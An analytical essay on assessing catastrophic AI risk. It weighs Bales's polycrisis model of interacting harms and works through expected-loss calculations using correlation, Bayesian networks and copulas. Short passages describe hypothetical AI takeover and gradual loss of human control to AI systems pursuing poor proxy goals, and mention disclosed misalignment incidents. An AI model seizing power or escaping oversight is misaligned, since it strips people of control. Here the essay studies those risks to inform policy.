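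The two sides disagree less about measures that produce evidence. Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals for identifying and studying risks, and argue that governments should pursue these first. Bommasani and colleagues also support incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues object that their proposals give regulators no particular role in either. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune in 2026 that existing US transparency laws would not cover the misalignment incidents OpenAI had disclosed, and that OpenAI's planned reporting framework would be voluntary. Anyone who wants regulators to wait for demonstrated harm therefore has good reason to support laws that require companies to look for it and report what they find.

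## The case that AI harms make each other worse

Incident databases list harms one at a time. A cyberattack that closes a hospital and a wave of false medical advice would be separate entries, even if the false advice kept patients away from the hospitals that were still open. If AI harms affect one another like this, an assessor who estimates each one alone and adds up the results could get the total badly wrong. Bales uses a polycrisis model to argue that the total would be far too low.

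### Three claims

Bales divides the model into three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct harms.
- Those harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total will be large enough to cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

The argument starts from the assumptions described earlier: many human institutions share power, people can keep up with the pace of change, no AI agent has insatiable goals, and AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and scientific research. The assumption about shared power is less demanding than it sounds. It holds even for the years after the Cold War, when the United States was far stronger than any rival, because other countries and companies could still limit what it did.

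The first claim is the easiest to defend. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, dangerous weapons, accidents, lower wages and unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. The claim can be true even if some of these never happen. Bales finished the paper in February 2025 and described the hacking abilities of language models at the time as rudimentary. The breaches of 2026 make it much easier to defend including cyberattacks on the list.

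The number of harms depends partly on how the assessor divides them. Bales points out that we could count disinformation spread on Monday and disinformation spread on Tuesday as two harms, but this would be neither natural nor useful. The division also affects the second claim, because if Monday's lies make Tuesday's more believable, counting them separately creates an apparent interaction between harms without changing the total damage. An assessor should therefore settle the list of harms before asking how they interact.

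### Four ways to weaken society's response

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Bales mentions a few links between particular harms. For example, hackers could steal the knowledge needed to build weapons that AI helped design, and people alienated by inequality might be more willing to believe disinformation. The main mechanism is more general. Some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to problems, which makes other harms more damaging. Harms can also form a loop in which disinformation disrupts the economy, the resulting unemployment alienates people, and alienated people believe more disinformation.

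Bales describes four ways this could happen. One is that unemployment and inequality damage the social contract. Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin, and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality grows, more people try to join the elite, both to avoid falling behind and to gain a share of its power. Those who fail may try to overthrow the elite, with support from a public that inequality has alienated. The conflict can lead to years of unrest or to attempted coups, leaving the state less able to deal with other problems.

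The evidence for this is mixed, even among the works Bales cites. In *Income Inequality, Fiscal Stimuli and Political (In)Stability*, Agnello, Castro and colleagues find, using data from a large panel of countries, that rising inequality makes government crises more likely. Fiscal stimulus reduces the effect, so a government may be able to prevent some of the damage. Posner (1997), in *Equality, Wealth, and Political Stability*, finds that higher average incomes make a society more stable but a more equal distribution does not, which counts against Bales. If Posner is right, countries that AI made both richer and more unequal might become more stable. Bales also cites a Kent Clark Center poll of economists on whether rising inequality is straining liberal democracy, but a poll measures expert opinion rather than the effect itself.

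Other research gives only partial support. Scheve and Stasavage (2017), in *Wealth Inequality and Democracy*, reviewed the evidence and found that it doesn't support the simple claim that wealth inequality leads to democratic failure. Ansell and Samuels (2015), in *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, are closer to Turchin, because they argue that democracy's survival depends on contests between rival economic elites. But they link democratic collapse to unequal ownership of land, while Bales expects AI to increase inequality through wages and returns on capital. Inequality may well contribute to instability under some conditions, but an assessor can't assume it will.

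Second, AI harms use up society's capacity. If small groups can carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, governments will have to spend heavily on stopping them, leaving less money and staff time for other problems. Bales's main example is the Covid pandemic, which at its peaks left the British health system with little spare capacity. Bales also cites research on disaster fatigue, in which repeated disasters wear down a community's resilience.

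Covid is good evidence that one large emergency leaves fewer resources for others that happen at the same time. It is weaker evidence of lasting damage, because hospitals regain capacity after a peak. AI harms would make each other worse in this way only if they occurred close together or one lasted a long time.

AI might also overload institutions even if no disaster occurs. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) describes governance as a loop in which institutions take in information, process it and respond, and lists "congested bureaucracy" as one of seven threats to it. For example, if AI makes it almost free to write an official appeal, an office used to 1,000 appeals a month might receive 50,000. Whether the office could cope would depend partly on whether its staff could use AI to process the appeals.

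Third, elites may fail to act because money protects them. A failure that closes a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one, and street violence matters less to someone in a gated community. Bales argues that the people with the most power would be less aware of the damage and have less reason to stop it. He cites Jared Diamond's argument that insulated elites contributed to the collapse of past societies.

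*Poor and Powerless* (2018), a cross-country study, supports half of this argument. It finds that income inequality undermines political equality and equal civil liberties in both democracies and non-democracies. That helps to show that the rich have more power in unequal societies, but not that they will use it to ignore problems. Cyberattacks can also harm the rich, who own banks and power companies and rely on private hospitals that need electricity. The argument is more convincing for harms that fall mainly on other people, such as unemployment.

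The last way is that disinformation and rapid change damage shared knowledge. People may believe false claims, distrust reliable sources and become unable to agree on what the problem is. Bales cites no evidence that this would make a society worse at solving problems. There is evidence for an earlier step in the argument, that language models can write disinformation roughly as persuasive as what people write. But Bales acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far. One of the cited studies of persuasion, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, found that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so persuasive AI could also improve shared knowledge.

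Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, set a useful standard for claims about gradual harm. They worry, for instance, that an assistant could keep agreeing with someone who distrusts their friends until that person struggles to consider any other view, even though each answer looked acceptable. They present this as a hypothesis, not evidence of harm. To test it, researchers would have to name a specific bad outcome, follow users over time and separate the assistant's effect from other influences. Bales's four mechanisms need similar tests.

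### From weakened institutions to existential catastrophe

For the third claim, Bales describes three possible paths and calls them all speculative:

- Extreme concentration of power: AI enriches a few people, companies or countries, surveillance and autonomous weapons protect them, and weakened institutions fail to stop them.
- Gradual loss of control: organisations that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, until AI systems make most of the decisions that shape society. They may serve narrow interests or pursue poor substitutes for what people want, such as economic output instead of wellbeing.
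- AI takeover: AI systems seize power, which is easier if people have already given them much of it and can no longer organise resistance.

The first path is in tension with the earlier argument. Bales expects AI harms to weaken states, but a dictator who can watch and control everyone runs a very strong one. Bales answers that some states might weaken while others grow stronger, or that a weak state might fall to a coup whose leaders then build a strong one. This removes the contradiction, but the catastrophe then depends on a particular sequence of events, which makes it less likely.

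As Bales words it, the third claim would be true even if the same catastrophe would have happened without the interactions. To find out what the interactions add, an assessor has to compare the harms acting together with the same harms acting separately.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that anyone who claims an existential risk must explain why the survivors of even a severe disruption could not recover. It also distinguishes between failures that spread from one system to another and failures with a shared cause. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives examples of both. A power cut can bring down the internet, which then causes more power cuts. A defect in one widely used AI model can appear in every product built on it, without any of those products damaging the others. Two AI harms that occur together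 may therefore have a common cause, so their timing alone does not show that one made the other worse.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Bales's model resembles the accumulative existential risk described in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). This kind of risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts it with decisive existential risk, the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, that leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline.

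Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens closely, and fake videos have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

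The scenario clearly describes how a weakened society could suffer more from a shock. However, Kasirzadeh argues more generally that a modest disturbance could set off the collapse, whereas blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for any society. To see how much of the damage comes from accumulation, we would have to imagine the same attack on a society with low unemployment and a trusted government.

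Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as the global disruption from Covid showed. This is a good reason to think that a collapse could spread everywhere, but not a reason to think it would be permanent. She leaves calculating probabilities and expected values to other work, and calls for computer simulations to test the accumulative hypothesis.

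The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses the distinction to criticise the survival stories of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. She argues that a technical plateau would not remove accumulative risk, because many less powerful systems could still make institutions fragile.

Vredenburgh compares the danger to a financial crisis, which can happen without one powerful bank causing it. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. While the system remained robust, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble didn't lead to stricter rules. After the 2008 crisis, central banks relied more on stress tests, which estimate whether banks could survive a sudden shock. She wants researchers to develop similar ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

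Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that their model can include both kinds of risk. They would not count it as a technical plateau if fairly weak AI systems drove humanity to extinction over hundreds of years, because the systems were powerful enough to cause extinction. They add that a risk's speed does not determine its outcome. AI systems could gather power slowly and then kill everyone, while a sudden nuclear war could leave survivors living at subsistence level.

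The reply keeps their formula valid but makes it harder to use. An assessor who gives the technical plateau a 50% chance after considering only whether AI will become superintelligent has set that probability too high. The assessor also has to consider whether weaker systems could destroy humanity over a long period.

### When harms offset each other

One harm can also make another less likely or less severe. In Bales's example, a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. In another commentary on the survival stories, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that rapid job losses could make people angry enough to support a ban on research into more capable AI, which would reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

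Cappelen and colleagues doubt that job losses would have such a lasting effect. They know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, and say it has usually led only to delays. The Luddites failed to keep machines out of the English textile industry in the 19th century. The closest exception they offer is New Jersey, where a law inspired partly by worries about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also point out that a ban in Europe might have no effect on the United States or China, and that AI becomes harder to remove as more of the economy depends on it.

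Vredenburgh's comparison with banks also suggests that an accident can prompt regulation only if it happens early enough and people recognise what it means. If a system absorbs every small failure until it is close to collapse, the first visible accident may come too late.

AI can also increase the capacity that Bales expects it to weaken. Bales mentions that AI could make governments work better, detect phishing emails and disinformation, and do more to strengthen computer security than to help attackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) notes that a system that helps defenders find weaknesses in software can also help attackers exploit them faster.

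The Federation uses a formula from national security in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and argues that AI may increase all three at once. A 20% rise in each would raise the risk by 73%, while better defences and institutions that cut each by 20% would lower it by 49%. Several small changes can therefore combine into a large one, but the formula doesn't settle whether AI makes things better or worse. *Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis* analyses 14 self-reinforcing dynamics behind the world's connected crises and likewise concludes that AI can both reinforce and counteract them.

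The same harm may have opposite effects at different times. In a country with a trusted regulator, a serious AI accident could lead to better rules within a year. After a decade of unrest and disinformation, the same accident might lead only to an argument about blame. Bales can therefore partly answer the examples of offsetting harms, because most of them depend on a society that can still learn from its mistakes. The answer works only if AI has reduced that ability on balance, which is the point in dispute.

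### Why plausible interactions may not raise expected harm

Bales makes a claim about expected harm but sets helpful interactions aside, arguing that harmful ones will probably dominate in the worst scenarios.

AI harms probably do make each other worse, but this conclusion follows partly from the choice of scenarios. Someone who studied only plane crashes would find many cases in which one failure made another worse, but would miss the flights that landed safely because a second system made up for the failure of the first.

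Suppose again that two AI harms would each cause 100 units of damage alone, but that they might also offset each other. There is a 40% chance that they do, reducing the total from 200 to 50, and a 10% chance that they make each other worse, raising it to 1,000. Otherwise, they don't affect each other. The expected total is (0.4 × 50) + (0.1 × 1,000) + (0.5 × 200) = 220, so interactions increase the expected damage. If the chance of the bad interaction is 5% instead of 10%, the expected total is 180, so interactions reduce the expected damage. A bad interaction is plausible in both cases, and we can't tell from Bales's argument which case we are in.

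A defender of Bales could argue that offsetting can at most reduce the damage in this example from 200 to zero, while a bad interaction could add thousands. Even a small chance of a bad interaction might then outweigh a large chance of offsetting.

This argument is strong when the separate harms are limited, but weaker when one of them could itself be a catastrophe. If an AI takeover has a 1% chance of killing eight billion people, its expected harm is 80 million deaths. An accident that killed 1,000 people but led to rules that halved the chance of a takeover would prevent 40 million expected deaths. The assessor therefore also has to count interactions that reduce harm, and can't ignore them just because the accident itself was small.

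Bales's best reply is that the paper was meant only to justify further study, not to show that interactions raise expected harm on balance. Bales does not claim to have shown that anyone should act to prevent a polycrisis.

The reply successfully defends the paper, but it also limits how an assessor can use the paper. Bales provides a list of harmful interactions to investigate. Before concluding that interactions increase the total risk, the assessor also needs an equally careful list of the ways AI harms could offset one another, and the probability and effect of each item on both lists.

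## Putting interactions into the calculation

Bales describes ways in which AI harms might make each other worse but gives no numbers. To work out what an interaction adds to expected harm, an assessor has to estimate how often the harms will occur together and how much damage they will then do.

Suppose each year there is a 10% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack closes hospitals, and a 10% chance that AI spreads false medical advice widely. Either would do 10 units of damage by itself. If both happen in the same year, patients who can't get into a hospital follow the false advice instead. This adds 500 units of damage to the 20 they would do separately.

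### Expected losses add even when harms are linked

Without the extra 500 units, the expected loss is the sum of two simple products:

E[L₁ + L₂] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] = (0.1 × 10) + (0.1 × 10) = 2

L₁ is the loss from the cyberattack and L₂ the loss from the false advice. The equation holds whether or not the harms are independent:

| Relation between the harms | Neither happens | Exactly one | Both | Expected loss without the extra damage | Expected loss with it |
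|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 80% | 20% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | 2 | 7 |
| Linked | 85% | 10% | 5% | 2 | 27 |
| Always coincide | 90% | 0% | 10% | 2 | 52 |

When the harms are linked, years with both and years with neither become more common. Without the extra damage, these changes cancel out and the expected loss stays at 2.

Correlation alone is therefore no reason to expect more total harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models assume their inputs are independent, although AI capabilities tend to improve together. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection. Assuming independence doesn't distort the sum of expected losses from separate events, but it can cause large errors when an assessor multiplies probabilities,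 such as the chances of success at each step of a cyberattack.

The equation uses each harm's overall probability, which must already include any effect of the other harm. Suppose hospitals closed by a cyberattack drive patients to chatbots, so the chance of a wave of false advice is 50% in a year with an attack and 10% in a year without one. The overall chance is then (0.1 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 14%, and the expected loss without the extra damage rises from 2 to 2.4. But if an expert's 10% was already the overall chance, raising it to 14% would count the effect twice. The assessor has to ask whether the expert meant the overall chance or the chance in a year without an attack. In the table, 10% is the overall chance.

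### When the damage exceeds the sum

With the extra damage included, the formula needs a third term:

E[L] = P(A) × a + P(B) × b + P(A and B) × d

Here a and b are the losses from each harm alone, and d is the extra damage when both happen. In the example, d is 500, so the expected loss is 2 + 500 × P(A and B). That gives 7 if the harms are independent and 27 if they coincide in 5% of years. Two assessors could agree on how likely each harm is and how much damage the pair would do, yet get expected losses of 2 and 52 because they assume different values of P(A and B).

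*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms as one of four criteria for systemic risk. It describes a language model whose biased outputs spread the same errors through hiring, lending and content moderation. In such a case, the errors are correlated, and together they do more harm than they would separately.

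Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and a qualified person applies to all ten. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject this person is one in ten billion. If they all use one model that makes the same mistakes everywhere, the chance is 10%. The expected number of wrongful rejections is one in both cases, but a person rejected by all ten has no job, which is much more than ten times as harmful as a single rejection. An assessor who objects to many companies using the same model therefore needs to show both that the failures are correlated and that the harm grows faster than the number of failures.

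### How much weight an interaction claim deserves

In the case where the cyberattack and the false advice coincide in 5% of years, one claim is that each will make the other much worse.

An assessor who relied on observed harm would probably give this claim no weight for a long time. The harms have a 60% chance of never coinciding in ten years, in which case the recorded loss would average only about 1 unit a year. A single year with both harms would raise the ten-year average to at least 52, so no ten-year record would average close to 27.

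A forecaster would also reject the claim, because any year has an 85% chance of no harm. Even in a year with a cyberattack, the chance of a wave of false advice is only 50%. But the interaction accounts for 25 of the 27 units of expected loss, so an assessor who left it out would miss more than 90% of the total.

The example so far has treated the interaction as certain. An assessor might instead give only a 10% probability that the harms are linked and do the extra damage, and otherwise expect no interaction. The expected loss is then (0.1 × 27) + (0.9 × 2) = 4.5. Even at this low probability, the possible interaction more than doubles the expected loss from 2. A probability of 8% would double it to 4.

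Splitting such a claim into parts helps because someone may believe one part and doubt another. Suppose the assessor sees a 40% chance that the extra damage is real and, if it is, a 25% chance that the harms are linked rather than independent. The expected loss is 0.4 × [(0.25 × 27) + (0.75 × 7)] + (0.6 × 2) = 6, which is 4 units more than if the extra damage were certainly not real. Of those 4 units, 2 would remain even if the harms were certainly independent, because independent harms sometimes coincide. The possible link adds the other 2.

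The same calculation should include offsetting interactions, in which one harm reduces another. For example, hospitals closed by a cyberattack might be unable to act on false advice, so the two harms together would do 10 units of damage instead of 20. Since the harms coincide in 5% of years, this would reduce the expected loss from 2 to 1.5. If the assessor gives this possibility a 50% chance, the harmful interaction 10% and no interaction 40%, the total is (0.5 × 1.5) + (0.1 × 27) + (0.4 × 2) = 4.25. The offsetting interaction lowers the total by only 0.25, although the assessor considers it five times as likely as the harmful one. It would have to be 50 times as likely to cancel the harmful interaction, because it reduces the expected loss by 0.5 units while the harmful one adds 25.

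An offset matters more if it reduces some larger risk, as the accident that leads to careful regulation does. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster that does 10,000 units of damage, which is an expected harm of 100 units. Suppose too that a hospital cyberattack would have a 50% chance of leading to rules that halve this risk for that year. Since the cyberattack has a 10% chance of happening, the expected reduction in harm is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 units. This cancels the 2.5 units that the harmful interaction added at 10% credence.

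### Losses that can happen only once

The extra term in the formula can also be negative. Suppose two threats each have a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people this century. Adding their expected deaths gives 1.6 billion, but this counts the same eight billion deaths twice in scenarios where each threat would have killed everyone on its own. If the threats are independent, the chance that at least one kills everyone is 19%, so expected deaths are 1.52 billion. If the same circumstances would trigger both, that chance is 10%, and expected deaths fall to 800 million.

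Correlation therefore lowers expected deaths here, while in the hospital example it raised the expected loss. The effect depends on whether each harm is already as bad as possible by itself. Linking two disasters is dangerous when society could survive either one but might not survive both, whereas two disasters that would each kill everyone can't do more damage together than one would alone.

Adding the probabilities of independent threats overstates the total risk, but the error matters mostly when the probabilities are large. Two independent threats that each have a 1% chance of causing extinction have a combined chance of 1.99%, which is close enough to 2% for most purposes. For ten independent threats at 10% each, the sum is 100%, but the true chance of extinction is about 65%.

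Outcomes that fall short of extinction need the same care. Sienicki and Sienicki define an existential outcome as extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. These can overlap, so the assessor cannot simply add their probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki instead divide the total according to whether a catastrophe happens first:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C)

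E is any of the three permanent outcomes, and C is a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe. If C has a 10% chance, a fifth of such catastrophes would be permanent, and people have a 1% chance of losing control gradually without a catastrophe, the probability of E is 2% + 1% = 3%. The equation doesn't assume independence, because a catastrophe either happens or does not. Leaving out the last term would be a mistake because some of the paths Bales describes involve no sudden disaster.

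### The chance of crossing a threshold

Some rules concern the probability of a large loss instead of the expected loss. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under such a rule, correlation between harms matters even when they cause no extra damage by occurring together. In the hospital example without the extra 500 units, linking the harms raises the chance of losing more than 15 units in a year from 1% to 5%, although the expected loss stays at 2.

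The choice of measure can also hide an interaction completely. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes two measures that banks and insurers use. Value at risk is the level that losses will stay within with a given probability, such as 95%. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the remaining worst cases. With the extra damage included, the expected loss is 7 units a year if the harms are independent and 27 if they coincide in 5% of years. The 95% value at risk is 10 units in both cases, so an assessor who reported only that measure would show no difference between them. The expected shortfall is 112 units in the independent case and 520 in the linked one.

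Linked risks also affect the ethical question of whether it is worse for many people to die together than separately. Keeney proved that avoiding catastrophes conflicts with sharing risk fairly, but he assumed that each person's risk was independent of everyone else's. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) point out that this assumption limits the proof's relevance to real catastrophes, and they extend the result to dependent risks. Dependent risks matter for AI because one faulty system could endanger everyone who relies on it.

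### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, with a table giving the probability of each event for every combination of the events that point to it. In the hospital example, an arrow could run from the cyberattack to the false advice. The network then needs three numbers:

- the chance of a cyberattack (10%)
- the chance of false advice in a year with a cyberattack (50%)
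- the chance of false advice in a year without one (about 5.6%)

These numbers give false advice an overall chance of 10% and make the two harms coincide in 5% of years.

A network with a different cause can give the same probabilities. Suppose neither harm affects the other, but there is a 4.7% chance each year that a flaw in a shared AI model causes both. In other years, each harm has an independent 5.6% chance. Again, each has an overall chance of 10% and they coincide in 5% of years. The assessor could not work out which network was right by counting how often the harms happen, but the answer would affect policy. If cyberattacks cause false advice, preventing every cyberattack would cut the chance of false advice to 5.6%. If a shared flaw causes both, better hospital security would leave the chance of false advice at 10%. Touzet and colleagues warn that the arrows are a strong assumption,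 which can be difficult to validate.

Large networks also need many estimates. An event that depends on three other yes-or-no events needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent Bales's circle of disinformation, economic disruption and alienation. The assessor can model the circle by giving each year its own set of events, so that disinformation in 2027 affects unemployment in 2028, which affects disinformation in 2029. Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of model feasible, but say that it greatly increases the number of inputs and the uncertainty.

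Researchers have mostly used or proposed these networks for parts of the problem. Barrett and colleagues, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, represent each cyberattack scenario as a separate network, which can capture links between the steps of an attack but not the effect of one type of attack on another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes networks for judging whether a risk has crossed a limit, but leaves open whether to build one large network or several small ones. Small networks would be easier to build but would leave out interactions between them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) identifies the lack of methods for correlated failures across AI systems as the most important gap in its framework.

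### Copulas

Losses can be of any size, so an assessor may need to model more than whether each harm happens. A copula describes how quantities vary together, separately from how each varies alone. It doesn't require the assessor to say what causes what. Perrier bases the method on Sklar's theorem, which for two losses states that:

F(x₁, x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂))

F₁(x₁) is the probability that the first loss is no more than x₁, and F₂(x₂) is the same for the second. F(x₁, x₂) is the probability that both losses stay within those limits, and C is the copula. The assessor has to supply a distribution for each loss, choose a type of copula and estimate how strong the dependence is. If a company replaces a human task with AI, the assessor can change the distribution for that task, the strength of its links to other tasks, or both.

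The type of copula can greatly affect estimates for the worst years. Suppose the losses from cyberattacks and from false advice have a correlation setting of 0.5. In a year when cyberattack losses are among their worst one in 1,000, a Gaussian copula, which comes from the normal distribution, gives about a 5% chance that losses from false advice are also among their worst one in 1,000. A t-copula with four degrees of freedom, which makes joint extremes more common, gives about 26%. For even rarer losses, the Gaussian figure falls towards zero, while the t-copula figure stays at about 25%.

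Records of ordinary years contain too few extreme losses to be much help in choosing between these copulas, so the assessor should calculate the result with both. If the decision changes with the copula, it depends on an assumption that can't yet be tested with the data.

The amount of information needed is a problem for either method. Jackson and colleagues note that five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten inputs have 45. The 24 risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues would have 276 pairs. Even if each risk could only happen or not happen, a complete joint distribution would need nearly 17 million probabilities. Jackson and colleagues warn that adding inputs to describe dependence can introduce so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose of adding them.

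Because expected losses add, the assessor can ignore the correlation between two harms if their combined damage equals the sum of their separate damage. Experts need to estimate joint probabilities only for pairs or groups of harms that would do much more damage together, or whose losses overlap. The simplest question to ask them is how likely one harm is in a year when the other has happened. Each expert's answer has to be consistent with the overall probabilities that expert has given.

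### Which risks belong to AI?

Interactions make it difficult to divide the total harm among its causes. In the hospital example with linked harms, preventing every cyberattack would reduce the expected loss from 27 to 1, assuming the chance of false advice stayed at 10%. Preventing all the false advice would also reduce it by 26, assuming the chance of a cyberattack stayed the same. An assessor who attributed 26 units to each harm would report an expected loss of 52 instead of 27. Bales notes in a footnote that careless attribution can cause double counting, but doesn't propose a way to avoid it.

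One solution is the Shapley value, which is the average amount a harm adds to the total across every order in which the assessor could count the harms. The cyberattack adds 1 unit if the assessor counts it first and 26 if the false advice is already in the total, so its share is 13.5. The false advice gets the same share, and the two add up to 27. These shares are useful for dividing up responsibility, but to decide whether to prevent cyberattacks, the assessor needs the 26 units of harm that prevention would avoid.

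Risk categories can overlap, so adding up their losses may count some harms twice. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Their experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for the first category and 21.0% for the second. The combined chance would be 21.5% if every catastrophe in the second category also belonged to the first, and could be as high as 42.5% if the two never overlapped.

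A similar problem affects estimates of AI's share of the world's catastrophic risk. In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave a 15% chance that such a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. The institute divided each expert's AI estimate by their estimate for all causes. The median share was about 67% with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress.

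The experts' reasons show that these shares depend partly on how each expert classified mixed cases. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave it a smaller share saw the other main dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

Suppose two experts agree that there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI alone, a 5% chance of one that needs both AI and an engineered virus, and a 5% chance of one without AI. If the first counts the mixed case as an AI catastrophe and the second counts it as a pandemic, the first will put AI's share of the total risk at 67% and the second at 33%. They expect the same events, but their shares differ almost as much as the median shares for rapid and slow progress. If a pandemic specialist also includes the mixed case in an estimate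 of pandemic risk, adding that estimate to the first expert's estimate of AI risk would count the mixed case twice.

The 67% also doesn't show how much lower the total would be without AI. AI might help prevent other catastrophes, for instance by speeding up vaccine development. If the risk without AI were 8%, AI would raise the total by only 7 percentage points, to 15%, even though it directly caused two-thirds of that 15%.

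The survey gives some indication of how experts think AI affects other dangers. With rapid progress, subtracting the AI risk from the total risk leaves about 5 percentage points. With slow progress, the AI risk is 2% and makes up 30% of the total, which suggests a total of about 6.7% and also leaves about 5 points. This estimate is rough because dividing one median by another doesn't give the exact median total. Still, it suggests that experts mostly expect rapid progress to add AI catastrophes without changing the other risks much. If they expect AI to make wars or pandemics more dangerous, they have apparently counted most of that increase as AI risk.

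### Which risk to reduce first

Interactions can change which risk it makes sense to reduce first. Suppose hospital cyberattacks have a 20% chance each year and false advice has a 5% chance, the two are independent, and the extra damage when both happen is the same as before. Making cyberattacks one percentage point less likely would save 0.01 × (10 + 500 × 0.05) = 0.35 units. Making false advice one percentage point less likely would save 0.01 × (10 + 500 × 0.20) = 1.1 units. If both reductions cost the same, it is better to start with false advice, even though it is less likely, because when it happens there is a 20% chance that a cyberattack also happens and causes the extra damage.

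The opposite is true for threats that would each kill everyone. Suppose one has a 20% chance and the other an independent 5% chance. Reducing the larger by one percentage point lowers the chance of extinction by 0.95 points, while doing the same to the smaller lowers it by only 0.8, because in a fifth of cases the larger threat would kill everyone anyway.

Success against one risk also changes the value of work on the other. If a government eliminated false medical advice, making hospital cyberattacks one percentage point less likely would reduce expected harm by only 0.1 units instead of 0.35. But eliminating one extinction threat makes work on the other more valuable, since the people that work saves will no longer die from the eliminated threat.

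A government can also try to reduce the interaction itself. Hospitals could keep emergency clinics that work without computers, which would limit the extra damage when both harms happen. Requiring hospitals and health chatbots to use different AI models could make the harms less likely to coincide, even if each remained just as common. With both harms at 10% again, the savings would be:

| Measure | Saving if the harms are independent | Saving if they coincide in 5% of years |
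|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of a cyberattack | 3 | 13 |
| Halve the extra damage | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Make the harms independent | 0 | 20 |

The first row assumes that the overall chance of false advice stays the same. Jackson and colleagues argue that models that give different totals for the damage can still be useful if the same measures work best in each. In both columns, halving the chance of a cyberattack is slightly better than halving the extra damage. Separating the AI models is the best measure in one column and useless in the other, so a government should find out whether the harms share a cause before paying for separation.

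## When model errors and extreme outcomes dominate the result

The expected harm figures so far depend on the models behind them being sound. But a model can omit a cause of harm or contain an arithmetic mistake, and when the stated risk is very small, the chance of such an error can matter more than the risk itself. Separately, when possible losses are very large, one extremely unlikely outcome may contribute more to the expected harm than all the others combined.

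### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose an AI company's safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of a catastrophe given that the argument for it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the probability a regulator needs is:

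P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates a risk at one in a million, but its argument has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in 1,000. The total risk is then (0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01), or about 11 in a million. More than 90% of that comes from the possible flaw, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

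A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Another study found mistakes, mostly from rounding and copying, in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

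An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Assessments of advanced AI are especially prone to failures of theory because no established theory predicts what such systems will do.

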